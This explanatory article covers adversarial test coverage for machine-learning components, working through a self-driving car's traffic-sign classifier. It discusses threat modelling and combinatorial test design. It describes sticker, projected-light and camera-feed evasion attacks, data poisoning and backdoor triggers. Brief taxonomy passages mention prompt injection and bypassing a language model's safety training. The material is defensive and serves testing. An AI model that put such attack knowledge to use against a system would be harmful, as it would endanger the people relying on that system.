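# Adversarial test coverage for machine-learning components, built from an analysis of possible attacks

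## Adversarial inputs and why software test coverage does not transfer

A machine-learning component is part of a larger system and gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In a self-driving car, for example, a traffic-sign classifier takes a camera image and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 30", which the car's planning software acts on. Engineers normally test such a classifier on photographs kept out of the training data and report the share it labels correctly. That share is a fair guide to how the classifier handles the images it ordinarily encounters, but a poor guide to how it handles images that somebody has altered to make it fail.

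Adversarial testing searches for adversarial images. Adversarial test coverage measures how much of the range of possible attacks the search has reached. Without this measure, someone reading a report that "no attack succeeded" can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the tester tried very little.

The survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes adversarial inputs as ones crafted to make a trained model give a confident wrong answer where a person would give the right one. A simplified classifier shows how a change too small to notice can do this. Suppose the score for "stop" is a weighted sum of the 65,536 pixel values in a 256 by 256 grey-scale image, with every weight either +*w* or −*w*. An attacker who knows the weights shifts each pixel by one grey level out of 255, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where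 it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by *w*, so the total drop is 65,536*w*. Random noise of the same strength raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its typical net effect is only √65,536 × *w*, or 256*w*. The deliberate change is therefore 256 times as effective as the noise, though a driver could not tell the two images apart. Over small changes, many real classifiers behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work. A tester who only adds random noise to photographs may never find the problem.

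### Four sets of inputs

Engineers need to define what there is to cover before they can say what a set of tests covers. Ashmore and his co-authors divide a model's possible inputs as follows.

| Set | Contents | Traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain, *I* | Every input the model can accept | Any 256 by 256 array of 8-bit numbers, including pure static |
| Operational domain, *O* | Inputs the model may receive in its intended use | A sign at dusk, or behind a fly on the camera lens |
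| Failure domain, *F* | Inputs the model may receive when something else in the system has failed | A sign behind a cracked lens |
| Adversarial domain, *A* | Inputs the model may receive while someone is attacking it | A stop sign with stickers that an attacker placed to change the label |

*O*, *F* and *A* are all subsets of *I*. Testing all of *I* is infeasible because the number of possible images in the example has nearly 158,000 digits, and almost all of those images look like static. The survey uses the fly and the crack to illustrate the difference between *O* and *F*. A fly is an effect of the environment and a crack is a state of the system, even if they leave similar smudges on the image. The sets are distinguished by the cause of an input, and they can overlap. A stop sign with stickers belongs to *O* if bored teenagers put them there and to *A* if an attacker did, and the pixels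 may be identical.

The cause determines where engineers look for test cases. For the failure domain, they can use the system's architecture to identify which faults would reach the model's input. Some faults will not, for instance because the system discards images from a camera that has failed its built-in test. For the operational domain, they can work from the requirements, which specify where the car will drive, in what weather and in which country. Ashmore and colleagues did not regard either task as solved, but each starts from a written document.

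The adversarial domain has no such document, since an attacker need not keep to the design. The survey recommends checking the model against known ways of generating adversarial inputs and against inputs crafted to cause other misbehaviour, such as a "not-a-number" error in the arithmetic. It warns that both checks face the problem of "unknown unknowns", and it lists measuring completeness over the adversarial domain as an open challenge.

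### How coverage works in ordinary software

Safety engineers have long had a working answer to how much testing is enough. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, define coverage as how far a verification activity has met its objectives. Their field is aviation, where developers seeking US approval for airborne software followed DO-178B, since replaced by DO-178C.

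The procedure combines requirements-based testing with structural coverage analysis. Engineers write down what the software must do, derive test cases from those requirements, and check the results. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of program statements that ran at least once, and branch coverage is the share of branches, such as the two outcomes of an if statement, that the tests took.

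Requirements-based testing and code coverage measurement each make up for a weakness in the other. Tests that engineers derive from the requirements cannot reveal a requirement that everybody forgot, but coverage measurement can show that some of the code never ran even though every test passed. *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) lists the possible explanations: the requirements are incomplete, the software has behaviour that nobody needs, or the test set is too small. An engineer can work out which it is by reading the unexecuted lines.

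For software whose misbehaviour could be catastrophic, DO-178B requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is an elementary true-or-false term, and a decision is a logical expression built from such terms. The tests must run every entry and exit point of the program, give every condition and every decision both of its values, and show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay fixed. MC/DC can require far fewer tests than exhaustive testing. An "and" with *n* inputs needs *n* + 1 tests instead of 2 to the power *n*, so ten inputs need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

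Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, work through a line of code that should return true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

Z := (A or B) and not (A and B)

Three plausible requirements-based tests set both inputs true, then only A, then only B, and the code passes all three. Analysis of the code's structure then shows that no test has given the "or" two false inputs, so the case where A and B are both false is untested. The missing case matters because if a programmer had mistakenly written just "not (A and B)", the code would have passed the same three tests but returned true when both inputs were false.

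In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, more than 75% of respondents called the MC/DC requirement difficult to meet, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many doubted that it caught enough errors to be worth it, although one case study did find important errors through the extra tests. Ashmore and Banks point out that full coverage does not guarantee correct code. Combined with requirements-based tests, however, it provides confidence that the requirements describe the software's behaviour, including what it does *not* do. Confidence about what the software does not do is the more valuable part for security, because attackers look for behaviour that nobody asked for.

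### Why the method fails for neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons. Ashmore and Banks examined the properties of conventional software that make test coverage informative and concluded that none of them holds for neural networks.

Requirements are the first part of software testing that does not transfer to machine learning. Engineers use machine learning for problems they cannot fully specify. For example, nobody has written an accurate, complete and unambiguous description of what a stop sign looks like to a camera. The training photographs take the place of that description, but they contain the requirement only implicitly, so a reviewer cannot read it and notice that something is missing.

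Engineers also cannot break the requirements for a machine-learning component down far enough. In conventional development, they derive requirements for the parts from requirements on the whole system, and continue down to small units of code. This traceable chain allows low-level test results to support a claim about the whole. A team can split "recognise British road signs" by type of sign or by weather, but no engineer writes a requirement for an individual neuron or weight.

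The most damaging difference is in the link between structure and behaviour. In the code example above, an untested combination of inputs corresponded to an untested piece of logic. The code that runs a neural network has hardly any logic of that kind. Many neurons pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. All neurons of this type use the same two-branch rule, and a single photograph will send some of them down each branch. One test image can therefore achieve full branch coverage of the rule while leaving the classifier's behaviour on every other image unknown. Ashmore and colleagues also argued in 2019 that high branch coverage of this code gives a tester little or no information about the trained network.

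For an attack, the consequence is easy to state. When a sticker turns "stop" into "speed limit 80", the processor runs the same program that it runs for a clean sign, with different numbers passing through it. There is no hidden block of code that a coverage tool could flag as unexecuted. Researchers have tried counting active neurons in place of executed branches, but Ashmore and Banks judged that no such measure yet gave the confidence that coverage gives for ordinary software. (They added a practical complaint: highly optimised hardware may not make the activity of individual neurons available at all.)

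They did think that other techniques could partly meet the same aims, including tests that cover the input, operational, failure and adversarial spaces. In effect, these tests cover the program's inputs rather than the program itself. Since testers cannot count individual images in the adversarial space, they can count kinds of attack instead, if they describe each kind precisely enough.

### Describing an attack and its result

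A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the traffic-sign classifier, it might be that the attacker wants the car to miss stop signs, owns a copy of the same car, and can put things on the sign but cannot touch the camera. An attack class is a group of attacks that manipulate the input or the training data in the same way. Stickers on the sign form one class. Small changes to the pixels of the digital image form another, which this threat model would exclude.

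With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to the input would do the most damage, as in the weighted-sum example. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The attack budget is the set of limits that testers place on an attack, such as a maximum change of 8 grey levels per pixel, stickers over at most 5% of the sign, 1,000 attempts, or an hour of computing time. A result without a budget means almost nothing, because an attacker who may repaint the entire sign will always succeed.

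Testers usually report either attack success rate or robust accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attack reaches its goal within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and testers attack those 950 and obtain a wrong label for 190 of them. The attack success rate is 190/950, or 20%. The robust accuracy is 760/1,000, or 76%, because the 50 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack also count as errors. The two measures can also treat the same result differently when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. If the goal is "speed limit 80" and the attack produces "no entry", the attack counts as a failure, but the wrong label still lowers robust accuracy.

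### Why a missing attack class flatters the result

An attacker needs only one class of attack that works, so the figure of interest is how well the component holds up against the class that it resists worst. Let *C* be the set of all attack classes that the threat model allows, and *T* the subset that the testers tried. For each class *c*, let *s(c)* be the survival rate, the share of attacked cases in which the component still gives the right answer under a fixed budget. Then

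min { *s(c)* : *c* in *T* } ≥ min { *s(c)* : *c* in *C* }

Survival in the weakest tested class is at least as high as survival in the weakest class overall. The two are equal if the set of tested classes, *T*, includes the weakest class overall. If the testers left that class out, survival in the weakest class they did test cannot be lower than in the one they omitted.

In an invented example, the classifier survives 76% of attacks with small pixel changes, 88% with artificial glare, 91% with a tilted sign and 31% with stickers. A team that never thought of stickers would report a worst case of 76%, when the true figure is 31%. Testing a thousand more angles of tilt would not bring the team any closer to it. Leaving out a class of attack can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged, whereas it can move an average in either direction. Here, leaving out stickers raises the average from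 71.5% to 85%, but leaving out tilt lowers it to 65%.

The inequality still understates the danger because a real attacker can choose a different class of attack for each sign. If pixel changes succeed against 24% of signs and glare succeeds against a different 12%, only 64% survive an attacker who has both methods, which is below the survival rate for either class alone. The error is in the same direction here, since removing a class of attack can never reduce the number of signs that survive. A weak search within a class also raises the measured survival rate.

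In conventional software, structural coverage can reveal a forgotten case by showing code that did not run. Machine-learning components lack this check, so nothing in the test results shows that an attack class was forgotten. The only protection is a list of attack classes, written before testing, that other people can inspect and dispute.

### From open challenge to safety guidance

The idea of covering the adversarial domain developed over about four years. In 2018 and 2019, much of the research tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019), co-authored by Ashmore, proposed four criteria inspired by MC/DC. The 2019 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson considered coverage of the inputs, and named and defined the adversarial domain. Ashmore and Banks combined the two approaches in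 February 2021. By then the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, had published two versions of its guidance on autonomous systems. The third version, SCSC (2022), cites both of those works.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Developers can use the SCSC guidance in building one. Objective COM2-5 of that guidance is to verify the algorithm with "an appropriate level of coverage".

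The SCSC does not quantify "appropriate" and expects developers to explain and justify how they have interpreted it. An illustrative table added in the 2022 version gives a little more guidance. For components of basic criticality, verification need only cover the operational inputs. The table lists coverage of the adversarial domain at the highest level of criticality, along with coverage of the failure domain and of the algorithm's internal features. The SCSC keeps the table in an appendix because it has less confidence in it than in the objectives.

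The SCSC has since issued a fourth version of the guidance (2024), and the US defence department's guidebook on testing autonomous systems (DoD, 2025) recommends both adversarial testing and assurance-case arguments. The 2022 guidance set a goal but gave no method for meeting it. For operational inputs, its discussion of COM2-5 suggests sorting scenarios by weather, road type and traffic level and then testing combinations of these, but it offers no corresponding scheme for attacks.

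## From threat analysis to a list of attacks

Security engineers use threat modelling, also called threat analysis, to work out how somebody might attack a system. It can supply the scheme for sorting attacks that the SCSC guidance lacks. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) describes five steps: stating the security properties the system should have, surveying its assets and their connections, selecting the assets that matter, identifying the threats to each, and checking whether known attacks could carry out those threats. A team that wants to measure coverage also needs the analysis to include a rating for each attack class and a written reason for every class left out.

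### Finding where an attacker can reach the system

The analysis starts with a diagram of the system's boundary and the data that flows across it. In the diagram for the traffic-sign classifier, light bounces off the sign and passes through a lens to the camera's sensor. The camera turns it into a digital image, software crops and rescales the image, the classifier assigns a label, and the planning software combines the label with a map. A second path starts in training, where a supplier delivers photographs, contractors label them, a training program produces the weights, and a server sends the weights to the cars.

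Engineers then mark each point where an outsider could change something. On the first path, an attacker can alter the sign, the light that falls on it or, with more effort, the signal in the camera's cable. On the training path, an attacker might add photographs to a public data set, change labels or swap the file of weights, perhaps to plant a backdoor trigger. Mauri and Damiani point out that the developer may not control much of this, because companies routinely get training data and ready-made models from other firms.

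Their worked example, a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants, shows why the diagram needs detail. Data loggers at the plants sign the sensor readings cryptographically, the energy company's platform adds labels, and the labelled readings go to a separate platform for training. An attacker who wants to corrupt the training data could inject false readings or flip the labels on genuine ones. Mauri and Damiani ruled out the first option because injected readings would lack a valid signature. They kept the second because the company adds the labels after the loggers sign the readings. An analyst who had drawn the training data as a single box marked "signed" would probably have ruled out both.

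The same reasoning applies to the car. If the camera signs every image, an attacker cannot swap images in the cable without being detected. But signing does not prevent an attack that uses a sticker on a stop sign, because the camera signs that image too.

### What the NIST taxonomy contributes

The team then writes a threat model for each entry point. A team that works from memory will tend to list the attacks it has already heard of, so a published taxonomy is a useful check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

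The first axis separates predictive AI, such as a classifier, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. The main attack classes differ between the two.

| What the attacker violates | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (users get timely, reliable service) | Poisoning; energy-latency attacks, which make the model slow or power-hungry | Data poisoning; prompt injection |
| Integrity (the system does its intended job) | Evasion; targeted, backdoor and model poisoning | Prompt injection; targeted and backdoor poisoning; misaligned outputs |
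| Privacy (data and model stay confidential) | Model extraction; reconstruction of training data; membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training data | Extraction of training data or prompts; leaks from users' conversations; compromise of connected resources |
| Limits on misuse | No separate category | Prompt injection |

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model, for example with a sticker. Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model itself. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model processes. Both halves of the taxonomy also include supply-chain attacks, in which a model is already poisoned when it arrives from a supplier.

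For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues name six attacker capabilities. Five are control over the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at deployment or some of the training data, and the ability to submit queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of poisoned examples. An analyst can use these capabilities to justify removing attacks from the list. Evasion with a sticker requires only control over the input, whereas data poisoning requires access to the training data. If the developer can show that no outsider has that access, the analyst can remove data poisoning from the list.

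The taxonomy adds a grey-box level to the knowledge axis, between white-box and black-box access. A grey-box attacker might know the network's design but not its weights, or have photographs similar to the training data.

The taxonomy has gaps that matter for the car. Vassilev and colleagues call it a starting point rather than an exhaustive list, and they leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to conventional cybersecurity. The taxonomy therefore has no entry for stealing the update server's password, which would let an attacker replace the classifier in every car. They also describe evasion as producing inputs similar to the originals, which fits a small sticker better than a poster that covers the whole sign.

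### STRIDE, ATLAS and attack trees

STRIDE is a set of six threats to consider at each point on the diagram: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft developed it in 1999, according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. Each threat violates one security property. Tampering, for example, violates integrity. In the *SecMLOps* (2026) procedure, a security engineer, a system architect and a data scientist fill in a matrix with one cell for each combination of system element and STRIDE threat. The matrix is useful mainly because a blank cell shows where nobody has thought about a threat.

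STRIDE has no agreed adaptation to machine learning, and two different methods share the name STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani keep the six threats but redefine the security properties, so that authenticity, for instance, means that the stated model verifiably produced the output. They work through the data, models and design documents from each stage of development, and list evasion among the attacks on deployed models. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, instead translate each threat into one kind of AI attack, so that tampering becomes poisoning and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. They designed the method mainly for language models, and an adversarial sticker fits none of the six rows in their matrix. A team that relied on the matrix for a traffic-sign classifier could therefore miss the most obvious attack, although the paper does recommend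 a tool for testing evasion.

ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the US research organisation MITRE, adds evidence of what attackers and researchers have done. It groups attack techniques under "tactics", the attacker's objectives at each stage, and links them to case studies. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives the current release as 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, with 16 tactics, about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, a security certification body, gives the same counts. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 112 techniques and sub-techniques, and 33 case studies for September 2025. A checklist based on ATLAS that September would be about a third shorter than one based on it the following May. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases,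 so a team should record which release it used.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also rated the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "demonstrated" is a separate rating. The entries can also help a team find attacks it has missed. For example, the entry on physical tools, which the threat-sharing project MISP reproduces, mentions printed stickers and decoys that mislead the model, and laser pointers and light bulbs that interfere with the sensor. A team that had considered only stickers could use this entry to add attacks with light to its list.

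An attack tree starts from one goal and works down to the ways of reaching it. If the goal is "the car misses the stop sign", the branches might be to disguise the sign, dazzle the camera, remove the sign or corrupt the classifier's weights. Some branches are alternatives, while others list steps that must all succeed. To disguise the sign with a sticker, the attacker must design a pattern that fools this particular classifier, attach it without anyone removing it, and keep the classifier fooled as the car approaches. STRIDE and ATLAS help a team find attacks, and the tree shows what each attack depends on, so the team can see what would justify crossing it off the list.

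### Rating feasibility and harm

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score each attack's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. An attack with freely available automated tools scores 5 for likelihood, and one that needs large resources and has no public tools scores 1. They call a product of 20 or more critical and a product of 5 or less low. They acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and that they have tried the method on only one chatbot.

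Other scoring schemes have the same weakness. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, which averages five scores from 1 to 10, including the potential damage and how easily an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Their three threats to the solar system scored 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2, all "medium risk". They warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the scoring is subjective, and recommend it only for a quick first look.

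*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) raises the more basic objection that security analysis is meant to protect a system from its surroundings. A score built around confidentiality, integrity and availability may therefore be a poor measure of the danger to a pedestrian. Safety analysis is meant to protect people and their surroundings from the system, and Khlaaf would treat threats as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment. For the car, this suggests that security specialists should rate how feasible each attack is, and the safety analysis of the whole vehicle should supply the harm rating.

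Khlaaf also criticises the use of failure mode and effects analysis, because engineers developed it for hardware parts that fail at random and at measurable rates. Mauri and Damiani begin with this technique, but the criticism only partly applies to them, because they use it to ask how each asset could fail or be misused, which requires no failure rates. However, the technique looks at one component at a time, so it can miss failures that arise from how components interact.

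### A threat table for the traffic-sign classifier

The table below applies these steps to an imaginary car approaching a stop sign. The grey-box attacker knows the classifier's design and has similar training photographs, while the black-box attacker can only hire the same model of car and watch which signs appear on the dashboard. The ratings are illustrative. For feasibility, 5 means almost anyone could carry out the attack and 1 means it takes rare access or skill.

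| Manipulation | Goal | Feasibility, white-box | Feasibility, grey-box | Feasibility, black-box | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sticker on the sign | Sign missed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Printed sticker on the sign | Sign misread | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Projected light | Sign missed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Projected light | Sign misread | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Replacement poster | Sign missed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
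| Replacement poster | Sign misread | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Altered camera feed | Sign missed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Altered camera feed | Sign misread | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

For the first three manipulations, a missed sign gets 4 for harm because the map may still warn the planning software about the junction. A misread sign gets 5 because the software also receives a false instruction, such as "speed limit 80". The altered feed gets 5 for both goals because it can affect every sign on the route.

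Knowledge of the classifier matters a lot for stickers, because the attacker has to compute a pattern that exploits the classifier's particular weaknesses. It makes no difference to someone who dazzles the camera with a lamp or covers the sign with a poster. The hard part of altering the feed is getting into the car's electronics. After that, the attacker can simply paste in a picture of a different sign.

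Multiplying the scores would give the altered feed a 5, which is "low" on Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's scale. A trivial nuisance that anyone could cause would also score 5. A team that dropped every attack below a threshold higher than 5 would not test the altered feed, even though it could affect every car of the same model if it came through a software update. It is safer to use the multiplied score to decide what to test first, and to require a separate reason for leaving any attack out.

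A useful record of omitted attacks gives the reason for each omission, the evidence for that reason, and the change that would reopen the question. For the altered feed, the team might write that the camera signs each image and the classifier rejects unsigned ones, cite the test of that mechanism, and commit to a review if the camera supplier changes. Mauri and Damiani argue that a team has to repeat the whole analysis anyway, because nobody's first attempt can list every way a machine-learning system might fail.

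If someone covers the stop sign with a well-printed poster of a "speed limit 80" sign, a classifier that outputs "speed limit 80" is right. Tests of the classifier alone would therefore show no error, yet the car may still drive through the junction without stopping. The map, the other sensors or the driver has to prevent this, so the attack belongs on the list of tests for the whole car.

### Tests on commercial cars

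Most published attacks on traffic-sign recognition target a research model rather than a car that people can buy. One exception is *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed signs in real driving conditions. A successful attack on one car does not show how common the weakness is.

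*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, tested four recent car models from leading brands against hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from detecting a sign. Since manufacturers keep their software secret, the team computed the stickers on two publicly available detection models and tried them on the cars, hoping the effect would transfer. They recreated three published attack methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, because their inventors had not released the code.

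Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both. These five pairings of car and sign, three attack methods and two source models gave 30 combinations. The team tried each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, in sunshine and at 5 mph. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

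In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. A higher reported transfer rate also did not mean more success against the cars. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, and fooled one of the cars, while FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and fooled none.

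Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to software that remembers a sign after the car has detected it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A car with this memory needs to detect a sign only once during its approach. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that does not exist, needs to work only once.

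They put this into a pair of formulas. Divide the approach into *m* segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₘ be the attack's success rates in the individual segments. Then

hiding success = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and appearing succeeds about 97% of the time. The usual research measure, an average over all camera frames, would give 50% for both.

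The correction also changes the results for white-box attacks on research models. RP2's success rate at hiding stop signs falls from 56.8% to 6.6%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's falls less, from 87.1% to 45.1%. When the team transferred SIB's attacks to other models, the corrected rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear. A memory that protects a car against missed signs can thus leave it more exposed to false ones, which is a good reason to rate the two goals separately.

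However, the memory cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the four cars showed no sign of it in the experiment and still resisted every attack. The hiding formula also multiplies the success rates as if the segments were independent. If a sticker that works at 20 metres usually works at 15 metres too, hiding will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The slow driving may have made the cars look more secure than they are. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the test approach of about 50 metres. At 30 mph it would take less than 4 seconds, so a sticker on a real road would have to fool the car for a much shorter time. The team estimated that the findings apply to at least 33.2% of the traffic-sign systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four. The study is strong evidence that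 success on a research model does not predict success on a product, but weaker evidence that the products are safe, especially since two of the old attacks worked every time on one of them.

### The dispute over small pixel changes

Much of the research on adversarial inputs concerns neither stickers nor posters. It considers an attacker who receives a correctly labelled image and may change its pixels by a small amount. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes

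*L*(*x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label, and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on that size.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that this problem has little to do with security. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences, yet could not find a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could notice. They proposed sorting attackers by the restrictions they actually face:

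- **Indistinguishable change:** the altered input must look identical to a given original. This was the category for which they found no convincing example.
- **Same content:** someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or distort the picture as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
- **Nothing suspicious:** a television advert that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant must sound innocent to the people in the room.
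- **Required content:** a spammer can write any message that gets through the filter and still advertises the product.
- **No restriction:** a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

Gilmer and colleagues used the stop sign as their main example. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and from any angle. This is far easier than designing a subtle pattern, which takes expertise and may not transfer to the car. Cars already have to cope with missing signs because the wind sometimes blows signs over. Gilmer and colleagues also argued that the norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images the change has a large norm.

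Defenders of the small-change problem usually reply that it tests the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box attacks similarly, saying that the assumptions are very strong but the purpose is to test a system against the most capable adversary. A precise limit on the change also lets different teams run the same test and compare results.

How well this reply works depends on which attacker the team has in mind. Someone who controls the camera feed can make any small pixel change and many larger ones. A classifier that fails against small changes must do at least as badly against this attacker, so a poor result is informative. A good result is much less informative because it leaves the larger changes untested. Neither result carries over directly to stickers. A sticker can change a patch of the image completely but cannot change the pixels around it, so a classifier might resist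 small pixel changes and fail against stickers, or the reverse.

Small pixel changes therefore belong on the list as one attack class, under the camera feed, but they cannot replace the physical attacks. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to give at least one convincing real-world example for any set of rules they study for security reasons. The altered camera feed is the best candidate here, but it is not entirely convincing, because an attacker with that much access has no obvious reason to keep the changes small.

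## Turning the attack list into countable test items

The threat table for the stop sign lists attacks worth testing, but each row is too broad for one test to cover. A sticker that fails at midday from 50 metres might work at dusk from 10 metres. Testers of ordinary software handle a similar problem with combinatorial testing, in which they describe each test by a few properties and count the combinations of those properties that their tests include.

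### Factors and levels

A factor is a property that varies between tests, and its levels are the values it can take. For the traffic-sign classifier, three factors come from the threat table and two more come from road conditions.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Sticker, projected light, poster, altered camera feed |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, grey-box, black-box |
| Goal | Sign missed, sign misread |
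| Distance | 10 m, 25 m, 50 m |
| Lighting | Bright sun, dusk, night |

A configuration takes one level from every factor, for example a black-box attacker who uses a sticker to make the car miss the sign from 25 metres at dusk. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 configurations. Testing each one means searching for an attack that works, not just taking a single photograph, so testing all 216 could take a great deal of work.

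Choosing the levels takes judgement. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) sorts physical attacks on sign recognition by whether they target the camera or the sign, and separates stickers, visible light and invisible light such as infrared lasers. A team could likewise split projected light into visible and invisible levels and add stickers on the camera lens. A reasonable rule is to separate two manipulations whenever the classifier could plausibly resist one but not the other.

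The coverage model turns the factors into a list of coverage items and defines when each item counts as tested. The items could be the 216 configurations, but testers usually count smaller combinations.

### Counting pairs of levels

The standard measure is t-way coverage, where *t* is the number of factors in each combination. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

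t-way coverage = (*t*-way combinations of levels that the tests exercise) / (valid *t*-way combinations)

With *t* = 2, the items are pairs such as "sticker, dusk". Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, gives a small example with four factors, *a* to *d*, each 0 or 1. The tests are 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. There are six ways to choose two factors, and any two factors have four possible combinations of values, which makes 24 pairs. The tests contain 19 of them, so 2-way coverage is 79%. The missing pairs include *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *b* = 1, *c* = 0, because *b* and *c* have the same value in every test.

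A stricter measure gives the same four tests a much lower score. Simos, Kleine and colleagues define "simple" coverage in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* as the share of factor combinations for which the tests include every valid set of values. Only two of the six factor pairs in Kuhn's example meet this standard, so simple coverage is 33%. Coverage figures therefore need to be reported with the formula used to calculate them.

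For the traffic sign, multiplying the numbers of levels for every two factors and adding the products gives

12 + 8 + 12 + 12 + 6 + 9 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 89 pairs

Each test covers ten pairs, because there are ten ways to choose two of its five levels. A covering array is a set of tests that together contain every *t*-way combination. The following array covers all 89 pairs in twelve tests.

| Test | Manipulation | Knowledge | Goal | Distance | Lighting |
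|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sticker | White-box | Missed | 10 m | Bright sun |
| 2 | Sticker | Grey-box | Misread | 25 m | Dusk |
| 3 | Sticker | Black-box | Missed | 50 m | Night |
| 4 | Projected light | White-box | Misread | 10 m | Dusk |
| 5 | Projected light | Grey-box | Missed | 25 m | Night |
| 6 | Projected light | Black-box | Misread | 50 m | Bright sun |
| 7 | Poster | White-box | Misread | 25 m | Night |
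| 8 | Poster | Grey-box | Misread | 50 m | Bright sun |
| 9 | Poster | Black-box | Missed | 10 m | Dusk |
| 10 | Altered feed | White-box | Missed | 50 m | Dusk |
| 11 | Altered feed | Grey-box | Missed | 10 m | Night |
| 12 | Altered feed | Black-box | Misread | 25 m | Bright sun |

No smaller array is possible, because there are 12 pairs of manipulation and knowledge and each test contains only one of them. Similarly, covering all 261 triples takes at least 36 tests, because manipulation, knowledge and distance alone form 36.

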